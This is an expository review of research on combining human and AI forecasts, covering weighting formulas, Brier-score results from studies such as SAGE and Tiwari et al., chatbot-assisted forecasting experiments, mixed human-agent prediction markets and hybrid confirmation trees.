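In the interest-rate example, giving a model's forecast of 0.55 a weight of 0.2 lowered the original forecast of 0.70 to 0.67. This worsens the Brier score from 0.09 to 0.1089 if the event happens and improves it from 0.49 to 0.4489 if it doesn't. The improvement of 0.0411 is more than twice the loss of 0.0189 because 0.70 is further from 0 than from 1. The change improves the average score as long as events like this happen less than 68.5% of the time, which is the midpoint of the old and new forecasts.

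Judging whether the weight was right requires a record of similar questions, because a single outcome can't show how often such events happen. If they happen 60% of the time, the best weight on the model is two-thirds, which lowers the forecast to 0.60. If they happen 75% of the time, the best weight is minus one-third, which raises the forecast to 0.75.

The same formula shows what shared errors cost. Write G for the crowd's Brier score, F for the model's and C for the average product of their errors, which is larger when they tend to be wrong together. The best weight on the model becomes

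λ* = (G − C) / (G + F − 2C)

Suppose the crowd scores 0.16 and the model 0.20. If C is 0.12, the best weight for the model is a third, and combining the two improves on the crowd's score by 0.013. If C is 0.15 and both scores stay the same, the best weight falls to a sixth and the improvement to less than 0.002.

If the two sources are equally accurate, G equals F, and the best weight is one half however much their errors overlap. An organisation whose people and bot perform about equally well will therefore find it hard to improve on the midpoint of their forecasts.

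### What the formula gained on 4,974 questions

Tiwari and colleagues tested the idea on questions from nine sources. The existing forecasts came from the prediction markets Polymarket and Manifold, forecasting crowds, and statistical models of things like economic series and conflict counts. The four language models did not see those forecasts. The researchers learned the weights separately for each source, using only questions that had already resolved, and then recalibrated the result.

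| Forecast | Brier score | Change from the existing forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Existing forecast, calibrated | 0.07573 | |
| Best language model alone | 0.09461 | 24.94% worse |
| Combination with one set of weights for all sources | 0.07428 | 1.91% better |
| Combination with weights for each source | 0.07319 | 3.35% better |

The 95% interval for the 3.35% runs from 1.80% to 4.90%. More elaborate methods, which let the weights vary with features such as the time left until the deadline, scored very slightly better, but the differences were too small to distinguish from luck. This supports using the simpler formula when people need to be able to inspect it.

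The gain was far from uniform. The score improved by 0.0048 on questions from INFER, a forecasting crowd, and by 0.0037 on Manifold. On Polymarket the gain was 0.0004, which could easily be zero. A similar pattern appeared when the researchers ranked the market and crowd questions within each source by how many people had taken part or how much they had traded:

| Participation | Average combined weight on the models | Gain in a separate, simpler test |
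|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 0.202 | 0.0020 |
| Second quarter | 0.149 | 0.0013 |
| Third quarter | 0.083 | 0.0007 |
| Highest quarter | 0.029 | 0.0001 |

This is probably because a large crowd has already found most of what a language model could add. The data don't prove it, because nobody assigned crowds to questions at random and busy questions may differ in other ways. But the explanation is plausible, and SAGE was designed to follow the same pattern, with the machine's share shrinking as more people forecast. A ministry with a panel of six analysts probably has more to gain from a model than a busy prediction market does.

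To test separate forecasting directly, the researchers also showed the models the existing forecast before asking for a number. The models' own forecasts became more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.098 instead of 0.102, but the largest improvement they could bring to the existing forecast fell by more than half, from 0.00153 to 0.00072. A manager who judged the models only by their own scores would therefore have chosen the worse setup for combining forecasts. The models' average distance from the existing forecast also shrank from 12.6 percentage points to 7.2, and their correlation with it rose from 0.60 to 0.84. Imitation of the existing forecast would explain all of these changes, though the test can't rule out other causes.

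There are good reasons to treat the 3.35% with caution. Some answers may have leaked to the models, even though their training data ended at least a month before each forecast date. On 1,173 later questions that the researchers had set aside, the gain was 0.0023, close to the main result, but the interval (−0.0004 to 0.0049) includes zero, so the test was inconclusive. The models also lacked search tools, which would probably have made them more accurate but given them much of the same news as the crowd.

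### Markets, crowds and epidemics

The AIA Forecaster, built by a laboratory at the investment firm Bridgewater, has search tools. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, compared its forecasts with prices on 322 prediction markets about politics, economics and technology, at five dates for each market. The market's Brier score was 0.111 and the bot's was 0.126. A weighted average of the two forecasts, with about a third of the weight on the bot, scored 0.106, about 4% better than the market alone.

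An organisation could ask a language model to combine the forecasts instead of using a formula. *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) tested this with human forecasts from a Metaculus tournament. Two models forecast 31 questions, were told the human crowd's median and were asked to update as they saw fit.

| Model | First forecast | After seeing the human median | Plain average of first forecast and median |
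|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Claude 2 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

Both models' forecasts improved, but averaging each model's forecast with the human median would have improved them more. The tests counted each question three times, once for every run of the model, so the result looks more certain than 31 questions can justify. The comparison also doesn't show whether the average beat the human median alone. These are old models, and newer ones may update better.

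Alur and colleagues found much the same in a newer system. When they gave a language model ten forecasts for the same question and asked it to produce a better one, it did worse than the simple mean, apparently because it focused too much on outliers. It beat the mean when they had it identify the points of disagreement and search for evidence on them, and the extra evidence seems to have helped.

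Averages of several forecasts are often too close to 50%. One reason is that each forecaster may have only part of the evidence, in which case several independent forecasts of 70% justify a higher combined forecast. Alur and colleagues corrected for this, and for language models' tendency to hedge, by multiplying the log odds of the average by about 1.73, which turns 70% into 81%. The correction improved the bot's score on one benchmark from 0.114 to 0.108. It is risky when the forecasters have all consulted the same chatbot. If ten people say 70% because they read the same answer, they have only one piece of evidence between them, and raising the forecast to 81% makes it overconfident.

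Epidemic forecasting is well suited to combining people with statistical models. Xu and colleagues point out that reports of an outbreak may change the outlook before any effect appears in a numerical series. They also describe health as a field with strong specialist models, which is a reason to give the human or language-model forecast a modest weight at first and raise it if the results justify doing so. Order matters too, because an epidemiologist who studies the week's published model forecasts before making their own is no longer a separate source, and the weight should reflect that.

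The closest comparison in Tiwari and colleagues' study covers 520 questions where the existing forecast was statistical. Adding language models improved the score from 0.174 to 0.169, with the clearest gain on economic series and almost none on weather or share prices. These results suggest that a second source can improve a good statistical forecast in some fields but adds very little in others, though they don't test an epidemiologist's judgement.

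### Setting the weights with a short record

Fitted weights need more data than most organisations have. Even with 1,610 forecasts, the 95% interval for the AIA Forecaster's weight ran from 12% to 47%. On a separate benchmark with 76 questions, it ran from 42% to 100%. A weight fitted to one year of a small team's questions would mostly reflect chance.

Tiwari and colleagues' method moves gradually from a weight fitted to all sources to one fitted to the individual source. After n of a source's questions have resolved, the weight fitted to that source counts for n / (n + 50), which is a sixth after 10 questions and half after 50. The weight fitted to all sources counts for the rest. Until 150 questions have resolved across all sources, the method does not change the existing forecast.

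A small organisation could use a simpler version. It could start by weighting the human and AI forecasts equally if it has no reason to think either source is better, or give more weight to the source that the published evidence favours. It should write the weight down before the questions open and change it only at fixed times, such as once a year. Otherwise someone can adjust the weight to get the forecast they wanted, and preventing this is the formula's main advantage over settling the forecast by argument.

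### The human weight can fall to zero

A formula fitted to maximise accuracy does not protect human judgement. If people's forecasts stop making the combined forecast more accurate, the best weight for them is zero, and a program that refits its weights every month will eventually give them that weight without anyone deciding to remove people.

People can cause this by copying the bot. If everyone on a team enters the bot's forecast with a few points of random variation, the team's forecast is the bot's plus noise, and the formula above puts all the weight on the bot. Even if a rule with fixed weights guarantees people 90% of the weight, the bot has nearly all the influence when people's numbers come from it.

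Alur and colleagues report a case that looks like this. On the benchmark with 76 questions, the fitted weight on the market price was 14%, with an interval that included zero, and the combination scored slightly worse than the bot alone (0.079 against 0.075). They also report a score of 0.075 for the bot when its prompt included the market price, and 0.085 when it didn't. If the two scores of 0.075 come from the same forecasts, the market had little left to add because the bot had already used its price, and the result doesn't show that the bot made the market's traders redundant.

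An organisation that wants people's estimates to count regardless of their track record can set a minimum human weight. Moving from the best weight λ* to another weight λ worsens the Brier score by E[d²](λ − λ*)², where d is the gap between the people's forecast and the machine's. The table assumes that the best human weight is zero. "Typical disagreement" is the root mean square of d.

| Guaranteed human weight | Cost if the typical disagreement is 10 points | Cost if it is 20 points |
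|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0001 | 0.0004 |
| 25% | 0.0006 | 0.0025 |
| 50% | 0.0025 | 0.0100 |

For comparison, the whole gain from adding language models in Tiwari and colleagues' study was 0.0025. Guaranteeing the human forecast a weight of 10% or even 25% therefore reduces accuracy only slightly when people and machine mostly agree. Guaranteeing it half the weight reduces accuracy a lot if they often disagree and the machine is usually right, and even more if the best human weight is negative.

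A small minimum weight gives people little influence, however. At 10%, a human forecast 30 points away from the machine's moves the result by 3 points, which will rarely change a decision. The minimum also gives people no power to approve the forecast or have it corrected. An organisation that cares mainly about accuracy may do better to let the human weight fall to zero while still collecting human forecasts. Collecting them takes time, but without them the formula has no data from which to restore the human weight if the machine gets worse.

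## Forecasting with an AI assistant or a model's prediction in view

In many organisations, forecasters will look at a model's prediction or question a chatbot while forming their own forecasts, instead of the organisation collecting human and AI forecasts separately. Experiments suggest that this can make people more accurate, but they give little reason to think that assisted people are more accurate than a good AI system working alone. The experiments also don't show which features of an assistant improve accuracy.

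### SAGE and the Hybrid Forecasting Competition

In the largest test, 1,085 people forecast 398 questions in IARPA's Hybrid Forecasting Competition from April to November 2019. An outside evaluation team ran a control group of 538 people on a platform with no charts or machine forecasts. The other 547 used SAGE. Both groups came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. SAGE's users earned $20 for each week they made at least five forecasts, and the most accurate could win prizes.

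Benjamin and colleagues assigned SAGE's users at random to three versions of the question page:

- 190 people saw news articles and a chart of past data.
- 158 people also saw a statistical model's forecast.
- 199 people could also switch models, change the data behind the forecast and adjust the result.

The standard model was ARIMA, which extrapolates a series from its own past values and past errors. Charts and model forecasts existed for only 177 of the 398 questions, so the three groups saw much the same page for the rest. SAGE also ordered each person's list of questions. It moved up questions that the person was likely to answer or that few others had answered, and hid those that already had plenty of forecasts.

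The pooling formula kept the most recent 40% of the forecasts on each question and gave less weight to the older ones among them. It gave more weight to people with good records, people who updated often in small steps, and people who wrote longer explanations with more sources. A machine forecast counted as much as the forecasts of eight average people, or four on questions without a data series, where the models were cruder.

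The best official version of SAGE had a Brier score of 0.3065 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.3398 for the best version of the control. This 9.8% improvement is consistent with the 10% that IARPA claims for the programme, although the agency does not say which system or measure its figure is based on.

### Where the 10 percent came from

The machine forecasts explain surprisingly little of this gain. Benjamin and colleagues recalculated the scores with one ingredient added at a time:

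| Forecasts in the pool | Share of SAGE's advantage reached |
|---|---|
| Control group's forecasts, pooled with SAGE's formula | 31% |
| The same, plus the forecasts of SAGE's users | 97% |
| The same, plus machine forecasts | 100% |

The second step roughly doubled the number of people, because the winning version of SAGE used the control group's forecasts as well as its own. So the hybrid beat the human-only baseline mainly because it used better statistics and more people. Some of the gain in the second step may have come from the model forecasts that 357 of SAGE's users had access to, but this calculation can't separate that effect from the effect of adding people.

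A second analysis covered only the questions for which the strongest model had a forecast. The pooled forecast of people who could see model forecasts scored 6% better than that of people who couldn't, while adding the model's forecast to the pool improved the score by only 2–3%. Neither gain was statistically significant on its own. Taken at face value, though, showing people the model's forecast helped more than pooling it did, which counts against hiding it from them until their forecasts are pooled. The forecasters were paid amateurs, who may gain more from an anchor than experts do.

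Benjamin and colleagues conclude that model forecasts helped skilled forecasters but not average ones. They rescaled the scores so that zero is average for a question and lower is better. On questions with charts, skilled people who saw a model's forecast scored −0.618, against −0.545 for skilled people in the control group. Across all questions, the control group had the best median score. But "skilled" here seems to mean the best quarter of scores in each group, rather than people known beforehand to be good. The group that saw the model's forecast also had the widest spread of scores, which makes its best quarter look better and its worst quarter look worse. The finding is therefore weaker evidence about expertise than it seems.

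The interactive version, which let users adjust the model, didn't help. It was intended to make people accept the model more readily, but they rarely used the controls.

An earlier trial in 2018 seemed to show that seeing a model's forecast did harm. Beger and Ward (2018), in *Assessing Amazon Turker and automated machine forecasts in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition*, analysed almost 49,000 forecasts and found that seeing a chart slightly helped people while seeing a model's forecast slightly hurt. Their own breakdown gives a reason to doubt both effects. These are the volunteers' average Brier scores, again on the wider scale:

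| What the group could see where data existed | Questions with a chart and a model forecast | Questions with no data |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Chart | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Chart and model forecast | 0.32 | 0.38 |

The groups differed at least as much on the questions with no data, where nobody saw a chart or a model forecast, so the volunteers in the third group were apparently simply less accurate forecasters. Among the paid workers, seeing the chart and model forecast made almost no difference (0.38 against 0.39).

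All of this concerns simple extrapolations that came without an argument, so it is now mostly out of date, but two results may still be useful. First, SAGE gave randomly selected users about 30 minutes of training in probability and in how to weigh a model against their own knowledge, and they then outperformed untrained users by 0.56 standard deviations. The training covered several things at once, so its lessons about models may not have caused the improvement. Second, when the researchers deleted human forecasts at random, pools that included a model lost less accuracy than pools without one, so a model may be most valuable to a team with more questions than it can handle.

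### A chatbot that gives advice

People can question a language model, ask it for reasons and test their own ideas on it, which SAGE's models did not allow. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues tested this in *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), a preregistered experiment, meaning they published their planned analysis before collecting the data. They recruited 1,152 people online and kept the 991 who passed an attention check and used their chatbot at least once.

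On 21 November 2023 the participants forecast six quantities for the end of December, including a share index, the rouble's exchange rate and the number of migrants arriving in Europe by sea. They could consult one of three assistants as much as they liked, up to a limit of 25 messages:

- The careful assistant was GPT-4-Turbo with instructions to act like a superforecaster. It was to start from how often similar things had happened, set out the evidence on both sides and give a range.
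- The overconfident assistant was the same model with instructions to neglect those past frequencies and be too sure of itself.
- The control assistant was a much weaker model with instructions not to give forecasts at all.

None had access to the internet. The researchers divided each person's distance from the true answer by the spread of the control group's errors to make the six questions comparable. Lower is better in every row of the table.

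| Error | Control | Careful assistant | Overconfident assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average person, all six questions | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Average person, without the bitcoin question | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Median, all six questions | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Median, without the bitcoin question | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

In the planned analysis, the careful assistant reduced the average error by 24% and the overconfident one by 28%. The difference between the two was not statistically significant.

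One question, about bitcoin's hash rate, had a large effect on this comparison. The hash rate measures the bitcoin network's computing power, and the correct answer was an enormous number, but many participants seem to have confused it with bitcoin's price. The median forecast in the overconfident assistant's group was five orders of magnitude higher than the other groups' medians, which put it much closer to the truth. Without this question, the careful assistant cut the error by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%, and the difference between them became significant. Schoenegger and colleagues hadn't planned to drop the question, so the result without it needs further testing, but the apparent confusion is a good reason to take it seriously.

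The experiment had no group without a chatbot because the researchers wanted everyone to spend similar effort on the task. They thought it unlikely that the control assistant made people worse, but the gains are still relative to people using an assistant that wouldn't forecast, rather than people working alone. The control assistant was both a worse model and forbidden to give numbers, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered.

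### Why did the flawed assistant help?

People who used the overconfident assistant had smaller errors, on average, than the control group, even though the assistant itself was bad at forecasting. When the researchers asked it directly, its answers missed by between 13% and 471%, whereas the careful assistant's missed by between 4% and 55%.

Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing the question with a capable model may have made people think harder, but Xu and colleagues point out that the experiment doesn't isolate the mechanism. The assistant may instead have stopped people from making wild guesses, which would explain the results at least as well. Few people know how many commercial flights are in the air, or even whether to answer in thousands or millions, so an assistant whose estimate is 50% too high would still greatly help someone who would otherwise have been wrong by a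 factor of ten.

The medians support this. In the control group, without the bitcoin question, the average error was 0.67 but the median was only 0.15, so a minority of very bad guesses made up much of the average. The overconfident assistant lowered the average to 0.47 but raised the median to 0.28. It apparently helped people whose guesses would have been far off and misled those in the middle. The researchers treat the median as a measure of how well the crowd forecasts, and on that reading the flawed assistant nearly doubled the crowd's error while improving the average individual's. Their description could also refer to the error of the median person, in which case the result would show that the typical individual did worse, not the crowd. With the bitcoin question included, the overconfident assistant's group had the best median, so the researchers draw no firm conclusion about crowds.

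This benefit may not carry over to yes-or-no questions. A probability can't be wrong by five orders of magnitude in the same way, and most people already know that it lies between 0 and 100%. On such questions, an overconfident assistant would prevent fewer wild guesses but could spoil just as many sensible ones. The experiment therefore doesn't justify using a poorly calibrated assistant, even though its headline result might seem to.

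Schoenegger and colleagues found no sign that weaker forecasters gained more than stronger ones, though they judged skill from a few short questions. Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, found larger gains for people of low ability, and found that the benefit also depended on how well calibrated people's beliefs were. In SAGE, skilled forecasters seemed to gain more. An organisation therefore can't assume that either its best or its weakest people will gain most.

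### Ming's pilot: does the style of use matter?

Averages may hide large differences in how people use an assistant. Vivienne Ming tried to measure these differences in a pilot study, *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (July 2026). Ming recruited students and other adults in Berkeley, California, put them in teams of three, and gave some teams one of four language models. Each team discussed ten questions from a set of 30 live Polymarket contracts, and each member then entered a separate forecast.

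The table gives Brier scores multiplied by 100, so always answering 50% scores 25.

| Forecaster | Number of people | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 | 14.4 to 15.0 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 10.4 | 9.7 to 11.0 |
| People who used the AI to check a guess | 9 | 31.7 | 20.6 to 42.7 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 3.8 | 3.5 to 4.1 |
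| AI alone, average of four models | | 5.5 | |
| Market price | | 3.5 | |

The study can't yet support the conclusion that style caused these differences. If style did cause them, this would be the most important finding in this area, because organisations could train people to use AI in the third way and expect them to outperform the AI.

Ming sorted people into the styles afterwards, from records of how they had worked, rather than assigning them a style. The people who reasoned back and forth also scored much higher on curiosity, intellectual humility and taking other people's perspectives, and somewhat higher on reasoning tests, so they might have done well however they used the AI. Ming acknowledges this and calls the comparison descriptive. She doesn't report whether the person doing the sorting knew the scores. If that person did, a successful exchange with the AI could easily have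 looked more thoughtful than an unsuccessful one.

Two of the groups had only nine people each, possibly from as few as three teams. Teammates discussed the same ten questions, so their forecasts weren't independent, and one team with an unlucky set of questions could shift a group's average considerably.

The 31.7 is especially strange because it is worse than the 25 that people would score by answering 50% every time, so this group didn't merely fail to learn from the AI. Someone who always gives 90% to one side would have to be wrong about 38% of the time to score that badly. The AI may have turned weak guesses into confident ones, but the interval runs from 20.6 to 42.7, so the group's true average could also be better than 25.

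The unassisted scores, by contrast, vary oddly little. Their narrow interval implies that most people's scores were within about a point of each other, even though each score covered only ten questions and the teams drew different ones. Ming notes that the low variation inflates some of the effect sizes. She also excluded one participant whose Brier score was below zero, which is impossible and suggests an error in the data.

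The 42 people who had AI scored about 13.6 on average, slightly better than people without AI and far worse than the AI alone. The broader meta-analyses of people working with AI show the same pattern. Even those who mostly adopted the AI's answers had nearly twice the AI's error, so they can't have copied its answers faithfully.

### Could the participants see the market price?

As a group, the nine best forecasters didn't beat the market, although Ming describes them as having "matched or exceeded" it. They scored 3.8 and the market scored 3.5. Their lead over the average of the four models was not statistically significant (p = 0.06).

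The bigger problem is that Polymarket's prices are public, and Ming does not report hiding them or telling participants not to look. Anyone who entered the market price would have scored about as well as the market, and close to what the nine achieved. Curious people would be the most likely to look, and curiosity was one of the traits that distinguished this group. This doesn't show that they did look, but copying a market price is a much simpler explanation than a rare form of reasoning with AI, and the study can't rule it out.

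Results from the assistant that withheld answers strengthen the suspicion. Ming gave 30 more people the weakest type of model she had used, retrained to ask questions and prompt reasoning instead of answering. Nine of them, or 30%, were in the back-and-forth group, compared with 21% in the main study, a difference that could easily be chance with so few people. They scored 4.2. A weak model that gave no answers can hardly have supplied much information, so either these people reasoned exceptionally well or they found good forecasts elsewhere.

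Withholding answers also had drawbacks. People who might otherwise have adopted the AI's answer scored 14.9, which was no better than people without AI and worse than the 10.4 their counterparts scored in the main study. Users rated their satisfaction at only about 1 to 2 out of 10.

Ming plans a larger, preregistered replication that will assign styles where feasible and fix the time of each forecast relative to the market. Fixing the time would make the comparison with the market fairer, but the replication also needs to hide the market price, or at least record who looked at it. Until then, the pilot justifies studying how people use assistants but doesn't justify choosing staff by personality test.

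### People and trained agents in one market

People and machines can also trade in the same prediction market, where each sees how the other's trades move the price. Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, used such markets to estimate whether 30 published findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. The markets ran in April 2023, before the results were public, with 97 active participants from six academic fields.

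The researchers trained the machine traders, which were not chatbots, on 402 earlier replications, using 41 features of each paper, such as its statistics, authors and where it appeared. Each trader represented a past study and bought "will replicate" or "will not replicate" contracts when a new paper resembled that study. People read the papers and traded with $25 per market. A formula adjusted the price after every trade, and the closing price served as the probability that the finding would replicate.

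Three fields had all three kinds of market. The table shows the average distance between the closing price and the outcome. Always forecasting 50% would give a distance of 0.5.

| Field | People only | People and agents | Agents only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 0.414 | 0.411 | 0.452 |
| Sociology | 0.536 | 0.424 | 0.472 |
| Psychology | 0.378 | 0.523 | 0.528 |
| Average | 0.443 | 0.453 | 0.484 |

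Chakravorti and colleagues conclude that the mixed markets consistently matched or outperformed the people-only and agent-only markets. Their results don't support this, because the people-only market did much better in psychology. On average, the people-only markets were slightly ahead, but five studies in each field are too few to put much weight on the order. In the three fields without a people-only market, the mixed market did better than the agent-only market in political science and worse in marketing and education.

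None of the markets was very accurate. The closing prices in the table's three fields give Brier scores of about 0.244 for people, 0.258 for the mixed markets and 0.262 for the agents. Answering 50% every time would score 0.25. The agents barely distinguished between the 30 studies, with all their closing prices between 0.61 and 0.76.

That uniform optimism seems to have outweighed some useful human doubt. The people-only markets closed below 50% on seven studies. The mixed market closed above 50% on six of those seven, and the people-only market was right about four of the six. Different trading in the two markets could explain some of this. But the researchers had tuned other market settings to balance the agents' influence against people's, and in the survey afterwards some people reported following the price trend, which in a market full of agents means partly copying the agents. People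 can have money in the market, and so a formal share of the influence, without their own views having much effect on the price.

### Choosing what the assistant shows, and when

SAGE compared people who saw only a chart with people who also saw a forecast. This is the cleanest test of adding a number, and it found at most a small gain. A number probably helps most when people don't know the scale of the answer, as with bitcoin's hash rate. For a probability on a familiar subject, it makes more sense to start with evidence, such as how often similar events have happened, because an analyst can do little with a bare "72%" except accept it or argue. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* notes that current bots can explain the reasoning behind their forecasts, so the organisation can show the research first and the number later.

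More evidence does not guarantee a better forecast. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) cites an experiment in which using a language model changed how broadly and deeply people thought about a strategic decision but did not necessarily make their predictions more accurate, particularly when time was short. A manager who judges an assistant by the quality of the analysts' notes could easily overrate it.

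**Before or after a first estimate.** None of these experiments tested whether it is better to consult the AI before or after making a first estimate, but recording an estimate first preserves an independent number for pooling. Ming found that people who started with their own view and asked the assistant to check it did worst, but writing down a number doesn't require asking the assistant to confirm it. A useful precaution is to keep the first estimate out of the conversation, so that the assistant can't simply agree with it.

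Schoenegger and colleagues tested a careful assistant and an overconfident one. They told the careful assistant to give evidence for and against its forecasts, but the two assistants' instructions differed in many other ways, so the experiment can't show that counterarguments helped. Counterarguments take little effort to request, and they may protect people who would otherwise look only for agreement. They can also do harm if the assistant objects just as persuasively to every forecast. Someone who rightly gives an event a 90% chance and then lowers it to 70% worsens their Brier score from 0.01 to 0.09 if the event happens. It is better to ask for the one fact most likely to change the forecast, and to let the assistant answer that it found nothing important.

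A second chatbot may be a poor source of objections to the first. Theodor Spiro's *The Oracle's Fingerprint* compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 resolved questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. This overstates how alike the models are, because their errors include the unpredictable part of each outcome, which even two perfect forecasters would share. Still, agreement between chatbots is much less reassuring than agreement between people who have done separate research.

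Spiro also looked for signs that AI was already swaying people. On 179 Metaculus questions that were open when ChatGPT launched, the crowd's forecasts later moved towards what the language models would have predicted, but the crowd's general progress towards the right answer could explain all of that movement. The test could easily have missed a small effect, and Metaculus forecasters are probably harder to sway than most office staff.

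An organisation can easily test the first of these choices. For each new question, it can toss a coin to decide whether forecasters see the assistant's number or only its evidence, and record their first and final estimates either way. After a year, it can compare the scores of the final estimates under the two conditions with each other and with the assistant's own scores. A small team will probably detect only a large difference.

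## Settling disagreements and limiting overrides

When a person and a machine give different answers, a pooling formula can combine them, but some decisions need a yes or a no. In many companies, a manager just changes the machine's number. Having a second person settle disagreements is more accurate than relying on people alone, though a good machine is often more accurate still. Letting one person change the machine's forecast helps in some circumstances and does a lot of harm in others.

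### The hybrid confirmation tree

In a hybrid confirmation tree, a person and a machine each answer a yes-or-no question without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person answers, and that answer is final. This arrangement beat AI advice in all ten datasets of *Beyond AI advice*. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compares it with the machine alone and with a three-person majority vote, in which the third person answers only if the first two disagree.

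Let h be the probability that a person is right and m the probability that the machine is right, and suppose that all their errors are independent. The tree reaches the right answer if the first person and the machine are both right, or if only one of them is right and the second person sides with that one. Adding up the probabilities gives

accuracy = hm + h²(1 − m) + h(1 − h)m

The first person always answers, and the second answers only when the first disagrees with the machine. The average number of people per question is therefore

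cost = 2 − [hm + (1 − h)(1 − m)]

where the bracket is the probability that the first person and the machine agree. The three-person vote has an accuracy of h² + 2h²(1 − h) and a cost of 3 − [h² + (1 − h)²]. The table shows the results when people are right 70% of the time.

| Arrangement | Accuracy if the machine is right 75% of the time | Accuracy if the machine is right 90% of the time | People per question |
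|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 70% | 70% | 1 |
| Three-person vote | 78.4% | 78.4% | 2.42 |
| Hybrid confirmation tree | 80.5% | 86.8% | 1.40 or 1.34 |
| Machine alone | 75% | 90% | 0 |

The tree's accuracy simplifies to h² + 2h(1 − h)m. The tree is right if both people would have been right, or if they would have disagreed and the machine is right. Replacing m with h gives the accuracy of the three-person vote, so with independent errors the tree beats the vote whenever the machine is more accurate than a typical person.

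This arrangement gives the machine a lot of influence. Two people who are each right 70% of the time would disagree on 42% of questions, and the machine's answer would decide all of those. Berger and colleagues emphasise that at least one human always approves the final decision, which is true in the sense that at least one person independently gave the same answer. But if the second person gives the same answer as the machine, the first cannot dispute the result, and if the first person and the machine make the same mistake, nobody else looks at the question.

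### When the machine does better alone

The tree overturns the machine's answer only if both people contradict it. So the tree beats the machine only if two people who agree with each other are more reliable than the machine is. The odds that two agreeing people are right are h² to (1 − h)², and the machine's odds are m to (1 − m). It follows that the tree is more accurate than the machine only if

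m < h² / [h² + (1 − h)²]

| How often a person is right | Machine accuracy above which the tree does worse than the machine |
|---|---|
| 55% | 59.9% |
| 60% | 69.2% |
| 70% | 84.5% |
| 80% | 94.1% |
| 90% | 98.8% |

Suppose again that people are right 70% of the time. With a machine that is right 75% of the time, the two people correctly overturn its answer on 12.25% of questions and wrongly overturn it on 6.75%, a net gain of 5.5 percentage points. With a machine that is right 90% of the time, correct reversals fall to 4.9% and wrong ones rise to 8.1%, a net loss of 3.2 points. Involving a second person takes time in both cases, but the overrides improve accuracy only with the less accurate machine.

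### Correlated errors in six datasets

Berger and colleagues tested the tree on six existing datasets. Two contained forecasts, and the others covered skin cancer (two sets of images), deepfake videos and criminal rearrest. The researchers combined answers that people and machines had already given, so no one gave their answers as part of a tree.

| | Hybrid Forecasting Competition | ForecastBench |
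|---|---|---|
| Questions | 52 | 422 |
| People | 111 paid online workers | 500 people recruited online |
| Machine | Time-series model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model |
| Tree's gain over the three-person vote | 10.4 points | 4.5 points |
| 95% interval | 8.4 to 12.3 | 2.8 to 6.3 |

The tree beat the three-person vote in all six datasets while using 28% to 44% fewer human decisions, and it also beat votes by 15 people. But the machine alone was more accurate than the tree in all six, including the rearrest data, where the machine was only slightly more accurate than individual people and the formula for independent errors would favour the tree.

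This probably happened because the errors weren't independent. People who read the same news tend to make the same mistakes, so a second person who agrees with the first adds less evidence than the formula assumes. Berger and colleagues model this by letting the others copy the first person's answer some of the time. If the machine and the other people each copy it on 40% of questions, while people are still right 70% of the time overall and the machine 75%, the three-person vote falls from 78.4% to 73.0%. The tree falls from 80.5% to 74.3%, slightly below the machine. The tree also needs fewer people, 1.23 per question instead of 1.40, because the first person and the machine agree more often. A manager could mistake this rise in agreement for a sign of quality, when accuracy has fallen.

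In five of the six datasets, people's answers were more closely related to one another's than to the machine's. This favours the tree over a vote among people, because the machine's answers add information that another person's might not, but it doesn't favour the tree over the machine alone. Two people must agree to overturn the machine's answer, and people who tend to make the same errors will sometimes agree on a wrong answer.

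The researchers also chose the machine's cut-off between yes and no to maximise the tree's accuracy, but fixed the cut-off for people's forecasts at 50%. The results held when they chose the machine's cut-off on one part of the data and tested it on another. But they never tuned the cut-off for people, which may have widened the tree's lead over the vote. The forecasters were ordinary members of the public, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024. In theory, the tree gains most when people and the machine are about equally accurate and make different mistakes. Professional forecasters and the best current bots are now about equally accurate, but none of the six datasets includes them.

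An organisation using the tree should make sure that the second person answers before learning the other two answers, as always happened in the datasets. Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Lee (2025), in *Guiding supervisors in artificial intelligence-enabled forecasting*, study a different arrangement, in which a planner may revise the AI's forecast and a supervisor then chooses between the two versions. A supervisor who knows that the planner is new, or that the AI was wrong last week, doesn't cast an independent third vote, so the formulas above no longer apply.

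### What a yes or no leaves out

The tree works on yes-or-no answers, so Berger and colleagues converted people's probabilities above 50% to yes and those below 50% to no. They assigned forecasts of exactly 50% at random.

This discards information that a forecast's user may need. Forecasts of 51% and 99% count as agreement, while 49% and 51% count as a disagreement and require a second person. Suppose an engineer gives a dam a 45% chance of failing this winter and a model gives it 5%. The tree counts both as "no" and treats the question as settled, although a 45% chance would justify an evacuation plan and a 5% chance might not. The tree also produces no probability, so nobody can compute a useful Brier score or check calibration.

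Moving the machine's cut-off helps with part of the problem because it lets an organisation trade missed events against false alarms, which a vote among people with fixed opinions cannot do. If the cut-off is so low that the machine always outputs yes, the final answer is yes if at least one person says yes. If it is so high that the machine always outputs no, the final answer is yes only if both people say yes. Settings in between give a balance between these extremes. A health agency might accept many false alarms to avoid missing an outbreak, while an investor might reject some good projects to avoid a bad one.

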